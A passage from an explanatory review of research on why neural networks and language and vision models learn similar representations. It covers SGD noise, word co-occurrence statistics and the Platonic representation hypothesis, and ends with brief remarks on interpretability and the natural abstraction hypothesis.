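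which is smallest at r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1. The noise therefore moves every run towards a representation in which x₁ counts twice as much as x₂, up to a rotation. If a second network receives 10x₁ in place of x₁, the ratio is still 2 to 1. With weight decay instead of gradient noise, the ratio would be 2 to 1 in the first network but 6.3 to 1 in the second.

*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves the general theorem, which covers deep linear networks of different widths and depths, placed between fixed invertible layers. Every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and overall scale. The networks only need to be at least as wide as the rank of the map they are learning, and extra width has no effect.

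An experiment could distinguish this from averaging. Without noise, the final representation depends on quantities that keep their initial values throughout training, such as D in the earlier exact example of feature learning. Greater width makes these initial values more alike across runs, whereas SGD noise removes their influence even in narrow networks. Theories of very wide networks usually let the learning rate go to zero before considering long training, which removes the effect of the noise. Ziyin and Chuang think the opposite order is closer to real training.

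They list several conditions that break the perfect match, including weight decay, transformed labels, and features that appear in only one network's data. The theorem is also hard to apply to ordinary networks because it predicts that all hidden layers of one network have the same representation. If that were true, Kornblith and colleagues could not have matched corresponding layers across networks so reliably.

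### Structure in the data

Many language models share features, such as a circle formed by the months of the year and a curve formed by historical years. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur together.

Simple word-embedding models such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate the PMI between words, the same quantity that Huh and colleagues use in their argument. Suppose the names of the four seasons have a PMI of 1 with themselves, 0 with adjacent seasons and −1 with the opposite season. The only vectors with these inner products are the corners of a square, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), up to a rotation. The seasons therefore lie on a circle in calendar order.

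Karkada and colleagues found that how often two month names occur together depends mainly on the time between the months. The eigenvectors of the PMI matrix are therefore sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair, with one cycle per year, usually has the largest eigenvalue and puts the months on a circle. The predicted shapes closely matched those of word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and of the internal representations of a large language model.

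In 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle after all the information about which months occur together was removed. Many other words are seasonal, and they are enough to recover the order of the months. For example, "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August. Models trained on different texts could therefore learn the same circle as long as the texts have similar seasonal patterns.

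The theory is exact only for word embeddings. Language models also adapt a word's representation to its context, for example when "May" could be a month or a verb, and the theory doesn't yet describe this.

### What separates these explanations from averaging

| Explanation | Only the width grows | Data change at fixed width | Architectures differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over units | runs agree more | learned kernels change, lazy ones don't | no reason to expect agreement |
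| Platonic representation hypothesis | models agree more if this makes them more capable | agreement survives if both datasets are rich views of the same world | capable models still agree |
| Identifiability | no effect once models reach the optimum | agreement survives if the best predictions stay the same | no effect if the outputs are the same |
| SGD noise, in linear networks | no effect above the necessary minimum | agreement survives invertible changes to inputs, but not to labels | depth has no effect |
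| Statistics of language | little effect once there are enough dimensions | representations follow the co-occurrence of words | little effect |

Either averaging or the capacity pressure that Huh and colleagues propose could explain why wider networks of one architecture agree more. Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty seeds at each of several widths from 16 to 256 on a small artificial task, and wider networks had more similar predictions and representations. Either explanation could account for this result too. Agreement up to a rotation doesn't identify the cause either, since averaging, identifiability and SGD noise all predict it.

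In the earlier findings, narrow networks shared an error that averaging over seeds could not remove. Limited capacity would explain this well, but finite-width theory also predicts such an error. Very large networks trained on small datasets developed blocks of layers that differed between runs, which suggests that capacity alone is not enough to make runs converge. This result fits the idea that the task and data must rule out alternative representations, since a small dataset rules out fewer of them.

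Two infinitely wide lazy networks have the same hidden kernels but different outputs on new inputs. Identifiability arguments assume that the outputs match, so they can't explain why these networks' representations agree. Agreement between different architectures, however, is evidence that the data and the task cause convergence, because averaging over many neurons gives no reason to expect it.

The strongest such evidence comes from networks trained on the same kind of data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared how models rank the distances between ImageNet pictures. Rankings from two families of vision models had a correlation of about 0.82. Rankings from six language models that read detailed captions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 within each class of picture. Wu and Khosla found a much lower correlation between language models, so these results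 depend strongly on the models and the texts. But agreement this close between different architectures must come largely from something they share, such as their data and training objectives.

### How far does agreement between pictures and text go?

Much of the apparent convergence between vision and language models may come from how researchers measured it. When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction for chance similarity to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Width therefore caused part of the trend, but only by raising chance similarity. Agreement about nearest neighbours still rose with ability, with a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours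 but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this comparison changes both whether the measure is local or global and whether it compares relationships or distances.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that vision and language models agree closely even on nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so the ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the collection. With so few pictures, the two models may choose the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model might match the car's caption with one about the same make.

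They tested this by adding more pictures and captions to the comparison:

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap.

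The claim that better language models agree more with vision models is also in dispute. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend levelled off for recent ones when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, but partly continued when it was measured by two of the original measures of language ability. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both groups agree that models of different kinds remain much less similar than models of the same kind.

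Noisy captions can also change which models seem best aligned. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), when each picture had one caption, a text encoder with 22 million parameters agreed more with vision models than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After a correction for caption noise, the encoder fell behind one family of language models on a video dataset. A trend in alignment with model size can therefore partly reflect how models handle incidental details of the captions.

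These results make convergence on a single model of reality look unlikely so far. They are compatible with data-based explanations, because pictures and text share broad categories but record different details. Koepke and colleagues note that even the broad agreement may come partly from overlapping internet data.

### What this means for interpretability and AI safety

Shared representations would make it easier to apply findings about one model to another. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of such regularities will support interpretability research, the study of how networks work internally, and help people oversee powerful AI systems. In a wide model, averaging over neurons is enough to make a finding about a layer's kernel apply to another seed. To apply a finding about a particular direction, researchers also need to know the rotation between the two runs. Applying findings across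 architectures requires an explanation based on shared data or identifiability.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed for AI alignment, holds that the world has compact summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, that are useful for prediction, and that many kinds of minds and machines learn to use the same ones. If this is true, an advanced AI system's concepts might correspond to human ones, which would make it easier to understand the system and specify its goals. For the hypothesis to hold, the structure of the world itself must drive convergence, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes. Current models are limited evidence for this because they all learn from material that people chose to record. Huh and colleagues also suggest that larger models may state fewer falsehoods if they converge on reality. Agreement between models would not be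 enough to show that they had, since models with similar training data can learn the same errors.
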